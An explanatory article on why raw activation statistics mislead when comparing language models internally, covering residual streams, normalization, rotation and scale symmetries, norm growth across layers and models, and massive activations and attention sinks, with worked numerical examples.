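# Why raw activation statistics mislead when comparing language models internally

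## What is being measured when two models' activations are compared?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. While processing an input, it computes many intermediate values, called activations, which anyone with the model's weights can record. Researchers compare activations to find out whether separately trained models develop the same internal organization, what further training changed, or whether a tool built for one model will work inside another. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) calls similarity between activations representational similarity, and similarity between outputs functional similarity. Models with similar outputs can have dissimilar activations. Outputs are also much easier to compare, because a given output column stands for the same class in both models. Activations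 have no such labels, so researchers must first decide which differences count.

### The residual stream and the activation matrix

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer alternates attention blocks, which move information between tokens, with feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out the computation. The model starts by looking up an embedding for each token, a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the model's width. Layer $l$ then updates the vector of token $i$ in two steps:

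$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(X_{\le i}^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

The attention block takes in the vectors of token $i$ and all earlier tokens, while the feed-forward block takes in only token $i$'s vector. Each block adds its output to token $i$'s vector rather than replacing it, so after any layer the vector equals the original embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes blocks as "reading" from it and "writing" to it. A block's output stays in the sum unless a later block writes its negative.

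A researcher who records the residual stream at one layer for $n$ tokens and stacks the vectors as rows gets an activation matrix with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, where $d$ is the model's width. Each row is one token's activation vector, and each column contains the values of one coordinate across all the tokens. Pythia-70m, a small open model that researchers often use for such work, has six layers and a width of 512, so a thousand tokens yield 512,000 numbers per layer. Most internal comparisons of models are computations on matrices like this one.

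### Normalization layers

Transformers also contain normalization layers, which stabilize training by rescaling a token's vector. The older version, LayerNorm, is

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $d$ numbers inside this one vector. The gain $\gamma$ holds one learned multiplier per coordinate, $\beta$ is a learned bias, and $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the subtraction of the mean and kept the rescaling:

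$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}$$

"Root Mean Square Layer Normalization" reports performance comparable to LayerNorm's with 7 to 64% less running time, and later model families such as Llama adopted the method. Implementations add a tiny constant under the square root in the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.

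With every gain at 1 and no bias, LayerNorm turns the vector (1, 1, 1, 5) into (−0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73), and RMSNorm turns it into (0.38, 0.38, 0.38, 1.89). The vector (10, 10, 10, 50) gives the same two results, because both formulas divide out the overall scale. Adding 100 to every coordinate of the first vector doesn't change LayerNorm's output, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean, but it changes RMSNorm's output to roughly (0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 1.03), where the original contrast between coordinates has almost vanished.

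The position of the normalization layer matters as much as its formula. The original transformer normalized after each addition, $\text{Norm}(x + f(x))$, where $f$ is a block. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives the arrangement that is now standard, known as pre-norm:

$$y = x + f(\text{Norm}(x))$$

with one more normalization after the final layer. The best placement is still under debate, and *Transforming Rank* (2026) cites several proposals for other positions, including more than one per block. In a pre-norm model the block receives a normalized copy of the vector, and the stream itself carries on unnormalized. An activation matrix recorded from the stream is therefore on a scale that the next block never receives. What that block computes depends on the direction of the vector far more than on its length, as McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of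 a Massive Activation*, point out.

### The basic statistics on a small example

Consider an activation matrix of four tokens and two coordinates:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 5 & 5 \\ 2 & 4 \\ 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The *mean* of each column is 3. (Normalization layers average along a row; the statistics for comparing models mostly average down a column.) Subtracting the means leaves the deviations (−2, −2), (2, 2), (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The *variance* of a coordinate is the average of its squared deviations, which for either column is (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5. The *covariance* of two coordinates is the average product of their deviations, here (4 + 4 − 1 − 1)/4 = 1.5. It is positive because tokens with a high first coordinate tend to have a high second one. These numbers together form the covariance matrix:

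$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

*Principal component analysis* finds the direction along which the tokens vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of $C$, the vectors that $C$ scales without turning. Multiplying $C$ by (1, 1) gives (4, 4), so the variance along (1, 1) is 4. Multiplying $C$ by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), so the variance along that direction is 1. The total variance is 5, so the first component accounts for 4/5 of it, or 80%.

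Two further measures apply to pairs of tokens. *Euclidean distance* is the straight-line distance between their vectors, and *cosine similarity* is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The first two tokens, (1, 1) and (5, 5), lie 5.66 apart and have a cosine similarity of 1, since they point the same way. The last two, (2, 4) and (4, 2), lie only 2.83 apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.8. So the pair farthest apart by distance is the most similar by cosine, and the closest pair is the least similar. Both measures are correct, but only distance takes length into account, so a researcher who picks one of them is also deciding whether length matters.

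### Why coordinates do not correspond

Two models' activation matrices usually have different shapes, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared 16 models, from GPT-2 variants to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and had to allow for different widths within a pair. Depths differ too. The sixth layer is the last in Pythia-70m but an early one in a large model, so researchers match layers by relative position. Wu and Khosla used the second-to-last layer of every model and then checked other depths.

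The rows can also differ because models use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. One sentence may become nine tokens in one model and twelve in another, so the tokens can't be paired one to one. Wu and Khosla averaged the vectors over each sentence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) includes a check that uses only words that form a single token in each model, and the results were consistent with the unrestricted ones.

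Such fixes pair up the rows, but the tokenizer can still affect the result. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) varied the tokenizer of multilingual models and measured how well the activations for different languages aligned. For English and German, alignment first reached 0.90 at layer 13 when the tokenizer was built from 419 languages, and at layer 10 when it was built from only those two. Comparing these models at layer 11 would show a clear gap, while comparing them at layer 14 might show very little. Such a gap is not purely a measurement artifact, because the tokenizer also shapes what a model learns.

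Two models can share an architecture, tokenizer and training data and differ only in the random seed of the training run. Their activation matrices then have the same shape, but subtracting one from the other still makes no sense. McClendon and colleagues identified the three coordinates with the largest values in each of three runs of Pythia-410m, at the token where such values concentrate. These coordinates were 357, 130 and 966 in one run, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. Coordinate 357 in the first run does not correspond to coordinate 357 in the other two.

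Blocks read from the stream and write to it through weight matrices, so one can rotate the whole stream without changing the model's output. This involves applying a rotation matrix $R$ to everything that writes to the stream and its inverse to everything that reads from it. The inverse cancels the rotation, so each block computes the same result as before. This also works with RMSNorm, because a rotation preserves a vector's length. Only the gain is tied to particular coordinates, and one can fold it into the weights that follow before rotating. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that the rotated model gives identical outputs on every input. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied a random rotation to a model with 200 million parameters, and the prediction error changed by less than it does between training runs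 with different seeds.

Rotating the small matrix $X$ by 45 degrees shows which statistics survive:

| Statistic | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Means of the two coordinates | 3 and 3 | 4.24 and 0 |
| Variances of the two coordinates | 2.5 and 2.5 | 4 and 1 |
| Covariance | 1.5 | 0 |
| Variances along the principal components | 4 and 1 | 4 and 1 |
| Distance between tokens 1 and 2 | 5.66 | 5.66 |
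| Cosine similarity of tokens 3 and 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Everything that refers to a numbered coordinate changes, and everything that refers only to the shape of the cloud of points stays put.

Independently trained models seem to differ by something close to an arbitrary rotation. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder (a network that rebuilds activations from a few learned directions, called features) on one of nine Pythia-70m models with different seeds, then applied it to the others. From the third layer on, the reconstructions were worse than guessing the average vector. Fitting a single rotation for each pair of models raised the explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. That figure probably overstates the match, because a few large directions can dominate explained variance. The features agreed less well. After the rotation, the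 average correlation between a feature's activity in one model and in another was only 0.25 to 0.44, up from almost zero. Rotation therefore accounts for much of the mismatch between seeds, but a good deal remains unexplained.

In practice, coordinates are somewhat less arbitrary than the theory implies. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found extreme values on particular coordinates, whereas a large signal would normally spread over many coordinates if the choice of coordinates were arbitrary. They provisionally attributed this to Adam, the usual algorithm for updating weights in training, which rescales its updates one coordinate at a time.

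### Three uses and one test

Researchers use activation matrices in three main ways when they compare models. A *similarity score* is a single number for how alike two models' matrices are on the same inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) avoids the mismatch between the models' coordinates by computing how similar every pair of inputs is within each model, then comparing the two tables of similarities. An *anomaly score* measures how far a new activation vector falls from those the model produces on ordinary inputs. An auditor may treat a high score as a warning and may want to know whether the same score means the same thing in another model. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read some property, such as a word's grammatical role, from activations, and its accuracy is evidence of how accessible that property is.

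All three call for statistics that change only when the model's behavior changes and that reflect more than a handful of values.

Researchers disagree about how much the first requirement demands. After a plain fully connected layer, the next layer's weights can undo any invertible linear map of the activations, including one that stretches one direction a thousandfold and shrinks another. Some researchers have concluded that a similarity score should ignore all such maps. Kornblith and colleagues disagree, and prove that such a score cannot distinguish between representations when a layer has at least as many coordinates as there are inputs and the inputs' vectors are linearly independent. They want a score to ignore only rotations, reflections and changes of overall scale.

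Normalization gives a separate reason to ignore only rotations and uniform rescalings when comparing residual streams. RMSNorm divides each vector by its own root mean square. Stretching some directions more than others would change that divisor by a different factor for each token, and no fixed adjustment of the weights could compensate. A rotation leaves the divisor unchanged, and a uniform rescaling cancels out. Rotations and uniform rescalings are therefore close to the full set of changes that leave a normalized transformer's behavior intact. This applies to rewritings of a single model. Two distinct models that behave alike may still deserve a low similarity score, because they may compute their answers differently.

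A statistic can meet the first requirement and fail the second. Rotating or rescaling activations doesn't change the share of variance on the first principal component. But Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this component held between 70 and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. They trace this to massive activations, which are single values hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical ones. Cosine similarity can fail in the same way. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, averaged activation vectors over all the tokens of an input and got a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for practically any pair of words, including random pairs. One early token had values so large that it determined the direction of the average regardless of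 the words. With the first token left out, related words scored reliably above chance at every layer tested in two of the three models that had needed the correction.

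## Why does a larger activation not mean a stronger signal?

Making every number in a pre-norm transformer's residual stream ten times larger need not change its predictions, because each block reads a normalized copy of the stream. The raw size of an activation therefore has no fixed meaning across models and is meaningful only relative to other quantities in the same model, such as the size of the blocks' outputs.

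### Multiplying the stream by ten

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, derive this freedom for models with RMSNorm. Choose a positive number $c$ and multiply by it all the embeddings and all the weights through which blocks write to the stream, including any biases added there. The stream now starts at $c$ times its old value. The first normalization layer cancels the factor, because the root mean square of $cx$ is $c$ times that of $x$:

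$$\text{RMSNorm}(cx) = \frac{cx}{c\,\text{RMS}(x)} = \text{RMSNorm}(x)$$

The block receives the same input as before and computes the same result, which its enlarged output weights then write at $c$ times the old size:

$$c\,x^{l} + c\,f(\text{RMSNorm}(x^{l})) = c\,x^{l+1}$$

The same step repeats at every layer. The last normalization layer removes $c$ before the model computes next-token scores, so the predictions stay the same. LayerNorm also cancels $c$, since multiplying a vector by $c$ multiplies its mean and standard deviation by $c$.

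With $c = 10$, each coordinate's variance grows a hundredfold and each distance tenfold, while cosine similarities and the first principal component's share of the variance stay the same. Rescaling can also affect tools outside the model, such as a probe trained with a penalty on large weights, which may score differently.

Rescaling the residual stream leaves a model unchanged only if the factor applies to everything that enters the stream. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes several partial rescalings that change the model. Doubling only the embeddings, for example, makes them count for twice as much relative to what the blocks write. Some models use the same matrix to look up embeddings and compute the final scores, so multiplying it by ten would also multiply the scores by ten. Dividing the last normalization layer's gain by ten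 cancels the change in the scores.

The small constant in the divisor makes the symmetry slightly inexact. If the constant is 0.00001, it hardly matters for a vector whose mean square is 1. But if the mean square is 0.0001, scaling the vector up by ten makes the normalized output about 5% larger, because the constant was a noticeable part of the divisor only before scaling.

Other designs need different adjustments. In a post-norm model, the first block receives the embeddings unnormalized, so multiplying them by ten changes what it computes, and each later normalization layer resets the scale of the stream. In models that normalize a block's output as well as its input, the output normalization cancels any factor in the block's output weights, so the factor has to go into the gain of the output normalization layer.

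### Rotating the stream

The freedom to rotate the stream requires one preparatory step, folding the gain $\gamma$ into the weight matrix $W$ that follows it. Both act linearly, so they merge into a single matrix (here $x$ is a row vector):

$$\text{RMSNorm}_\gamma(x)\,W = \text{RMSNorm}(x)\,\big(\text{diag}(\gamma)\,W\big)$$

For any rotation $G$, $\text{RMSNorm}(xG) = \text{RMSNorm}(x)\,G$, so the surrounding weights can absorb the rotation. *ARO* (2026) stresses that the embeddings, all the layers and the output head must share one rotation because they all use the same residual stream.

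LayerNorm needs more work. It subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, and a general rotation moves that direction. The remedy is to write LayerNorm as a centering step followed by RMSNorm:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \text{RMSNorm}(xC), \qquad C = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

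Multiplying by $C$ subtracts a vector's mean from each of its coordinates. Building $C$ into everything that writes to the residual stream keeps the stream's mean at zero, so RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm. The converted model gives the same outputs, but its residual stream vectors have no component along (1, 1, …, 1), so their norms can be smaller than in the original model.

Rotating an activation vector can remove an extreme value without changing the vector's norm (its length). If a token in a model of width 4,096 has an activation of 1,000 at one coordinate and zero everywhere else, a suitable rotation spreads this evenly, so that every coordinate has an absolute value of 1,000/√4,096, or about 15.6. Kurtosis, a common measure of how far a few values stand out, falls from 4,096 to 1 when computed as the average fourth power of the coordinates divided by the square of their average square.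 *QuaRot* (2024) rotates models to remove outliers so that the models can run with 4-bit numbers.

The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix survive. Rotation turns the covariance matrix $C_x$ of the activations into $G^\top C_x G$. If $v$ is an eigenvector of $C_x$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then

$$(G^\top C_x G)(G^\top v) = G^\top C_x v = \lambda\, G^\top v$$

so the direction has turned, but the variance along it is the same.

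Without the preparatory step, the gain stays in place and an RMSNorm model permits far fewer rotations and reflections. Sweeney (2026) proves in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that if no two coordinates have the same gains in every layer, the only ones permitted are reorderings of the coordinates combined with sign flips. Coordinate 17 of one model may then be coordinate 203 of an equivalent model with its sign flipped. Sweeney checked five public models and found no two coordinates with the same gains in every layer. Applying permitted reorderings and sign flips to seven models changed the output scores by at most 0.000128, whereas flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed them by 105.8.

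Reordering the coordinates moves an extreme value to another position but doesn't change its size. So the largest activation is well defined for a model as released, and surveys of these maxima across model families are not meaningless. But the maxima depend on a choice of coordinates that could be different without changing the model's outputs.

Separately trained models seem to differ partly in this way. Li and Shen aligned pairs of models by fitting changes of scale and rotation, along with other transformations inside the blocks, and then interpolated between their weights. For language models with 160 million parameters, the prediction error barely rose between the two models. Without such alignment, interpolating between independently trained models usually works badly.

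### Stretching one coordinate

Rescaling each coordinate separately, by contrast, changes the normalization layer's divisor by a different factor for each token. The vectors (2, 4) and (4, 2) both have a root mean square of 3.16. Multiplying their second coordinates by ten gives (2, 40) and (4, 20), with root mean squares of 28.3 and 14.4. The weights after the normalization layer can divide the second coordinate by ten, which restores both directions. But the block receives the first vector at 11% of its proper size and the second at 22%, so no single correction to the weights can fix both.

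The four-token matrix with rows (1, 1), (5, 5), (2, 4) and (4, 2) shows how differently the two kinds of rescaling affect the usual statistics:

| Statistic | Original | Everything × 10 | Second coordinate × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variances of the two coordinates | 2.5 and 2.5 | 250 and 250 | 2.5 and 250 |
| Variances along the principal components | 4 and 1 | 400 and 100 | 250.9 and 1.6 |
| First-component share | 80% | 80% | 99.4% |
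| Distance between tokens 1 and 2 | 5.66 | 56.6 | 40.2 |
| Cosine similarity of tokens 3 and 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.99 |

Standardization is a stretch of this kind, so it generally produces activations that no equivalent version of the model would have. It may still be worth doing, but it changes the geometry as well as the units.

The gain can also change which of two coordinates is larger. If a coordinate is 30 after division by the root mean square and its gain is 0.02, the next block receives 0.6, which is less than it receives from a coordinate of 1 with a gain of 1.

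### How far norms differ between layers and models

Norms usually grow with depth, for a reason that Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, trace to the addition itself. When a block adds an update $u$ to the stream,

$$\|x + u\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + 2\,x \cdot u + \|u\|^2$$

The norm shrinks only if the update points against the stream strongly enough for the middle term to outweigh the last one. If the stream starts with a norm of 1, sixty-four updates of length 1 bring it to about 8 when each is at right angles to the stream, and to 65 when all point along it. In Figliolia and Millidge's experiments, norms in standard models were up to 120 times those in a redesigned model that controls the growth.

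*LayerRoPE* (2026) describes the growth of activation norms with depth as well known in pre-norm models and lists several designs that limit it. Some scale down a block's normalized input more in deeper layers, some also normalize the block's output, and some replace the single residual stream with several. Two models can therefore have very different norms at the same relative depth because their designs differ.

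*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), a study of arithmetic, compares the residual streams of GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B at five layers of matched relative depth. All three models have a width of 4,096, so width can't explain the differences. From the first of these layers to the last, the mean norm increased by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama. At each layer, the norms in GPT-J and Pythia were between 4.8 and 20.1 times those in Llama. If the clouds of activations had the same shape, the variances in GPT-J and Pythia would be about 23 to 404 times those in Llama.

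Llama had the smallest norms and the highest accuracy. It solved 99.6% of the addition problems, compared with 84.2% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia. This doesn't show that small norms help, since the models differ in many other ways, but it fits poorly with the idea that larger activations carry a stronger signal. Kumar and colleagues measured the norms only at the final "=" of one fixed prompt format, so the ratios may differ at other tokens. They also repeated their analyses with every activation vector scaled to length 1.

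The same differences of scale affect steering, which adds a chosen vector to the stream to change the model's behavior. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model needed strengths of 5 to 25, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model needed 100 to 250. The paper suggests that Qwen's generally larger norms are one explanation. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) set the strength for a Llama model to the same fraction of the norm as for a Qwen model. The strengths were 2 in Llama and 60 in Qwen, and the effects were qualitatively the same. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) also sets strength as a fraction of the norm when comparing models, because norms grow with model size.

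### How far norms differ between tokens

Within one layer of one model, norms vary much less, at least for the tokens researchers have mostly studied. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, measured norms on 5,918 question-and-answer pairs. From the fourth layer on, the standard deviation was at most 8.5% of the mean in their four main models and at most 14.6% across all eight they tested. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, found that this percentage, averaged over layers, was between 2.3% and 3.6% in seven models.

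Both studies recorded only the last token of each text, so they left out the first token, where massive activations tend to appear and the norm can be far larger than elsewhere. Their results therefore support treating norms as nearly constant at the last token, but not across a matrix that contains every token.

Guda's lower figures are probably also partly due to the prompts. There were only 40, and many were rewordings of the same questions with strict instructions about the form of the answer. Guda found a spread of 3.6% in a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, while Dalili and colleagues found 5.4 to 12.8% in the later layers of a Gemma model of the same size. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) also found much wider variation in Gemma than in Llama and Qwen, and they suspect Gemma's extra normalization layers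 are the cause.

Tight clustering is also less informative than it looks. Guda points out that the norms of random vectors with many coordinates cluster anyway, with a spread of about 1.1% for 4,096 independent, normally distributed coordinates. A large value that hardly varies between tokens also makes norms cluster. If one coordinate is always 100 and the rest of the vector has a length of 10 for one token and 20 for another, the norms are 100.5 and 102. They differ by 1.5%, although the length of the rest of the vector has doubled.

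### What a raw norm can still tell

Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether the norm, or length, of an activation vector carries meaning. They trained probes to recognize truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from raw activation vectors, from the same vectors scaled to length 1, and from the norm alone. Scaling to length 1 made little difference, and probes given only the norm did little better than chance. But the norm affected how well steering worked. When they turned vectors strongly toward a concept, letting the norm grow a little reduced the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by up to a factor of 1.8.

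This doesn't contradict the scale symmetry, which requires everything in the stream to grow together. Enlarging the vector at one layer leaves the later blocks' writes at their old size, so each of them turns the vector less. For a write at right angles to the stream, the angle of the turn is

$$\theta = \arctan\frac{\|u\|}{\|x\|}$$

A perpendicular write of length 10 turns a vector of length 10 by 45 degrees, one of length 100 by 5.7 degrees and one of length 1,000 by 0.6 degrees. Figliolia and Millidge note that the block can't adjust its write to each token's norm, because the normalization layer has removed the norm from its input. The block can make larger writes to match the typical norm at its layer, but weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, discourages that.

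Norm growth may therefore weaken the later layers of deep models, a problem that *DepthBench* (2026) calls the "Curse of Depth". Figliolia and Millidge cite evidence that one can often skip these layers with little loss. They allow that small updates in late layers may partly be useful refinements of a nearly finished prediction, though they think the architecture is also to blame.

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes the size of the norm as also important in training, during the backward computation that works out how to adjust the weights. Multiplying a normalization layer's input by ten leaves its output unchanged but makes that output ten times less sensitive to a change of fixed size in the input. Gradients with respect to the stream shrink accordingly, so, like activations, they are not directly comparable across models.

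Within one layer of one model, if a token's norm is twice the usual, later writes of a given size will turn its vector about half as far. The norm alone isn't enough to draw this conclusion between models, but the ratio of the size of a block's write to the norm of the stream is, because any overall factor $c$ multiplies both and cancels.

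## What are massive activations and outlier dimensions, and which models have them?

When Llama 2 7B processes a short sentence, its residual stream at a given layer contains about 40,000 numbers. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a median magnitude of about 0.2 at a middle layer, but the four largest values were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. They named such values massive activations. In this model, these values appear at only two coordinates, 1415 and 2533, and only on the first token and the first period or line break.

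A massive activation is a single number, at one coordinate of one token, while an outlier dimension is a whole coordinate whose values are unusual across many tokens. Sun and colleagues compared the two using an older rule, which counts a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its magnitude exceeds 6 in more than 25% of layers and on more than 6% of tokens, in more than 90 of 100 texts. Ten coordinates qualified in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, and none had massive activations. This is partly because of the rule, since 6% of a 4,096-token text is about 246 tokens and massive activations occur on only a few.

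A rule based on variance can confuse massive activations with outlier dimensions, since one value of 2,600 among 4,096 tokens gives its coordinate a far larger variance than the rest. To tell them apart, the variance can be recomputed without the few extreme tokens. It drops sharply if a massive activation caused it and hardly changes if the coordinate is unusual across all tokens. The difference also matters because outlier dimensions can carry useful information. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that some of them help the last layer predict frequent tokens.

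### The 2024 criterion

Sun and colleagues count a value as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median, a definition they call loose. Chen and colleagues apply it strictly and take the median over the coordinates of the same token.

Whether an activation exceeds the threshold of 100 depends on the arbitrary scale of the residual stream. Its ratio to the median doesn't, although the ratio still depends on the choice of coordinates. McClendon and colleagues note that small models show the same pattern at lower values, which can fall below the threshold. They also found that in a model with 51 million parameters, the ratio rose during training even though the massive activation shrank, because the median fell faster.

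Massive activations also appear on different tokens in different models. Sun and colleagues found them only on the first token in Llama 2 13B, but in Mixtral-8x7B they also found them on punctuation and on words such as "and" and "of". Dropping the first token from an activation matrix therefore removes all of them in Llama 2 13B but leaves some in Mixtral.

### Large values that hardly depend on the input

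Across 100 texts, the largest activation in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, or 5.5% of the mean. In Llama 2 13B, it averaged −1,278 with a standard deviation of 14.6, or 1.1%. These activations are nearly constant relative to their size, but 141 is hundreds of times the standard deviation of an ordinary coordinate, which is around 0.5. The fluctuations of a massive activation can therefore dominate a statistic that adds up raw variances.

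To test whether the model uses these values, Sun and colleagues changed them at the layer where they first appear and ran the rest of the model as usual. Setting four values to zero in Llama 2 7B raised its perplexity from 5.47 to infinity and cut its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values had no effect. Setting the massive activations to their average over many texts had almost no effect, and perplexity stayed at 5.47. They concluded that massive activations act as biases, meaning constants that the model needs but that carry little information about the particular input.

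Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on many more models. Replacing the values with their averages was again nearly harmless. Zeroing them was not always damaging, though:

| Model | Original perplexity | After zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | about 26 million |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 172 |
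| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B. In other models, altering massive activations tended to do the most damage where the values rise abruptly in early layers, stay flat and then drop just as abruptly. Gemma-7B is an exception, and they found no reliable predictor of the damage. The near-constancy of massive activations thus holds up across models, but their importance varies, even between two sizes of Gemma 3.

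### How the extreme value forms

Several papers from 2026 trace how massive activations form inside trained models. The process usually starts with the first token. Because this token can attend only to itself, an attention block applies the same fixed linear map to it in every text. This steers the token toward a particular direction, almost regardless of which token it is. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tried every vocabulary item in the first position of seven Llama and Qwen models, and more than 98% of the items developed massive activations. Periods and line breaks can develop them in a similar way because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

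The next step happens in an early feed-forward block. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a single coordinate of this block's input triggers massive activations. In Llama 3.2 1B it is coordinate 894. In one example its value was 8.8 for the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 for the others, and no other coordinate of the first token reached 2. When they fed the block random vectors, it produced massive activations if the largest number was at coordinate 894, but not if they moved that number to coordinate 0 or 1742.

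The block's formula explains why one moderately large input can have such an effect:

$$\text{FFN}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot W_{\text{up}}h\big)$$

SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. If the trigger coordinate has a large value $x$, both factors in the bracket grow in proportion to $x$, so their product grows with its square:

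$$\text{FFN}(h) \approx x^2 \sum_j \alpha_j\,\omega_j$$

Here $\omega_j$ is column $j$ of $W_{\text{down}}$, scaled to length 1, and $\alpha_j$ is a number that depends only on the weights. Doubling $x$ quadruples the output. In Llama 3.2 1B, one column accounts for 99.98% of the sum of $\alpha_j^2$. Most of that column's weight is on a few coordinates, where the massive activations appear. Mao and colleagues found a trigger coordinate in all six models they examined, at a different position in each. In some models, its value has to be very negative rather than very positive.

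*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* gives a slightly different account, in which the trigger is a direction rather than one coordinate. Its derivation assumes that SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged. Mao and colleagues tested this by measuring the cosine similarity between SiLU's input and output, and got 0.97 in Llama 2 7B but only 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They concluded that the assumption holds in one of the six models. The two accounts differ on the details of the trigger but agree on the quadratic growth.

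The normalization layer before the feed-forward block also contributes. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that, at layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the normalization layer's learned gains enlarge the first token far more than other tokens, and the feed-forward block then amplifies the result.

### From extreme value to attention sink

Once a block has written the extreme values, they stay in the residual stream because later blocks only add to it. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, the values that the middle blocks add to these coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations. Near the end of the model, one or more blocks cancel the massive activations by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

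The layer where massive activations are cancelled can affect the result of a comparison. They are cancelled in layer 31 of 32 in Llama 2 7B, and in layer 32 in Llama 3 8B. At the output of the second-to-last layer, which Wu and Khosla used for their 16 models, the first token therefore still has its massive activations in Llama 3 8B but not in Llama 2 7B.

In between, each block receives a normalized copy of the stream. Suppose a token in a model of width 4,096 has one value of 2,000 and ordinary values of about 0.2. Its root mean square is about 2,000/64, or 31, so RMSNorm turns the large value into 64 and the ordinary ones into about 0.006. Two such tokens therefore become nearly the same vector, even if their ordinary values differ. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports cosine similarities close to 1 between such tokens.

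Attention heads can use this constant vector as a default. A head compares the current token's query vector with each available token's key vector, then converts the scores into weights that must add up to 1, even if no token is relevant. A token whose key is always nearly the same is a convenient place to put this weight, and in many heads the queries match that key better than they match others. Researchers call a token that attracts attention like this, regardless of its meaning, an attention sink.

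Mao and colleagues tested the link between massive activations and the attention sink by overwriting the trigger value of the first token in Llama 3.2 1B. With the original value of 8.8, this token received 89% of the attention in the next layer, averaged over heads and ten sentences. With a value of −7.5 or lower, the massive activations disappeared and the share fell to about 46%. The massive activations therefore account for much of the sink, but not all of it.

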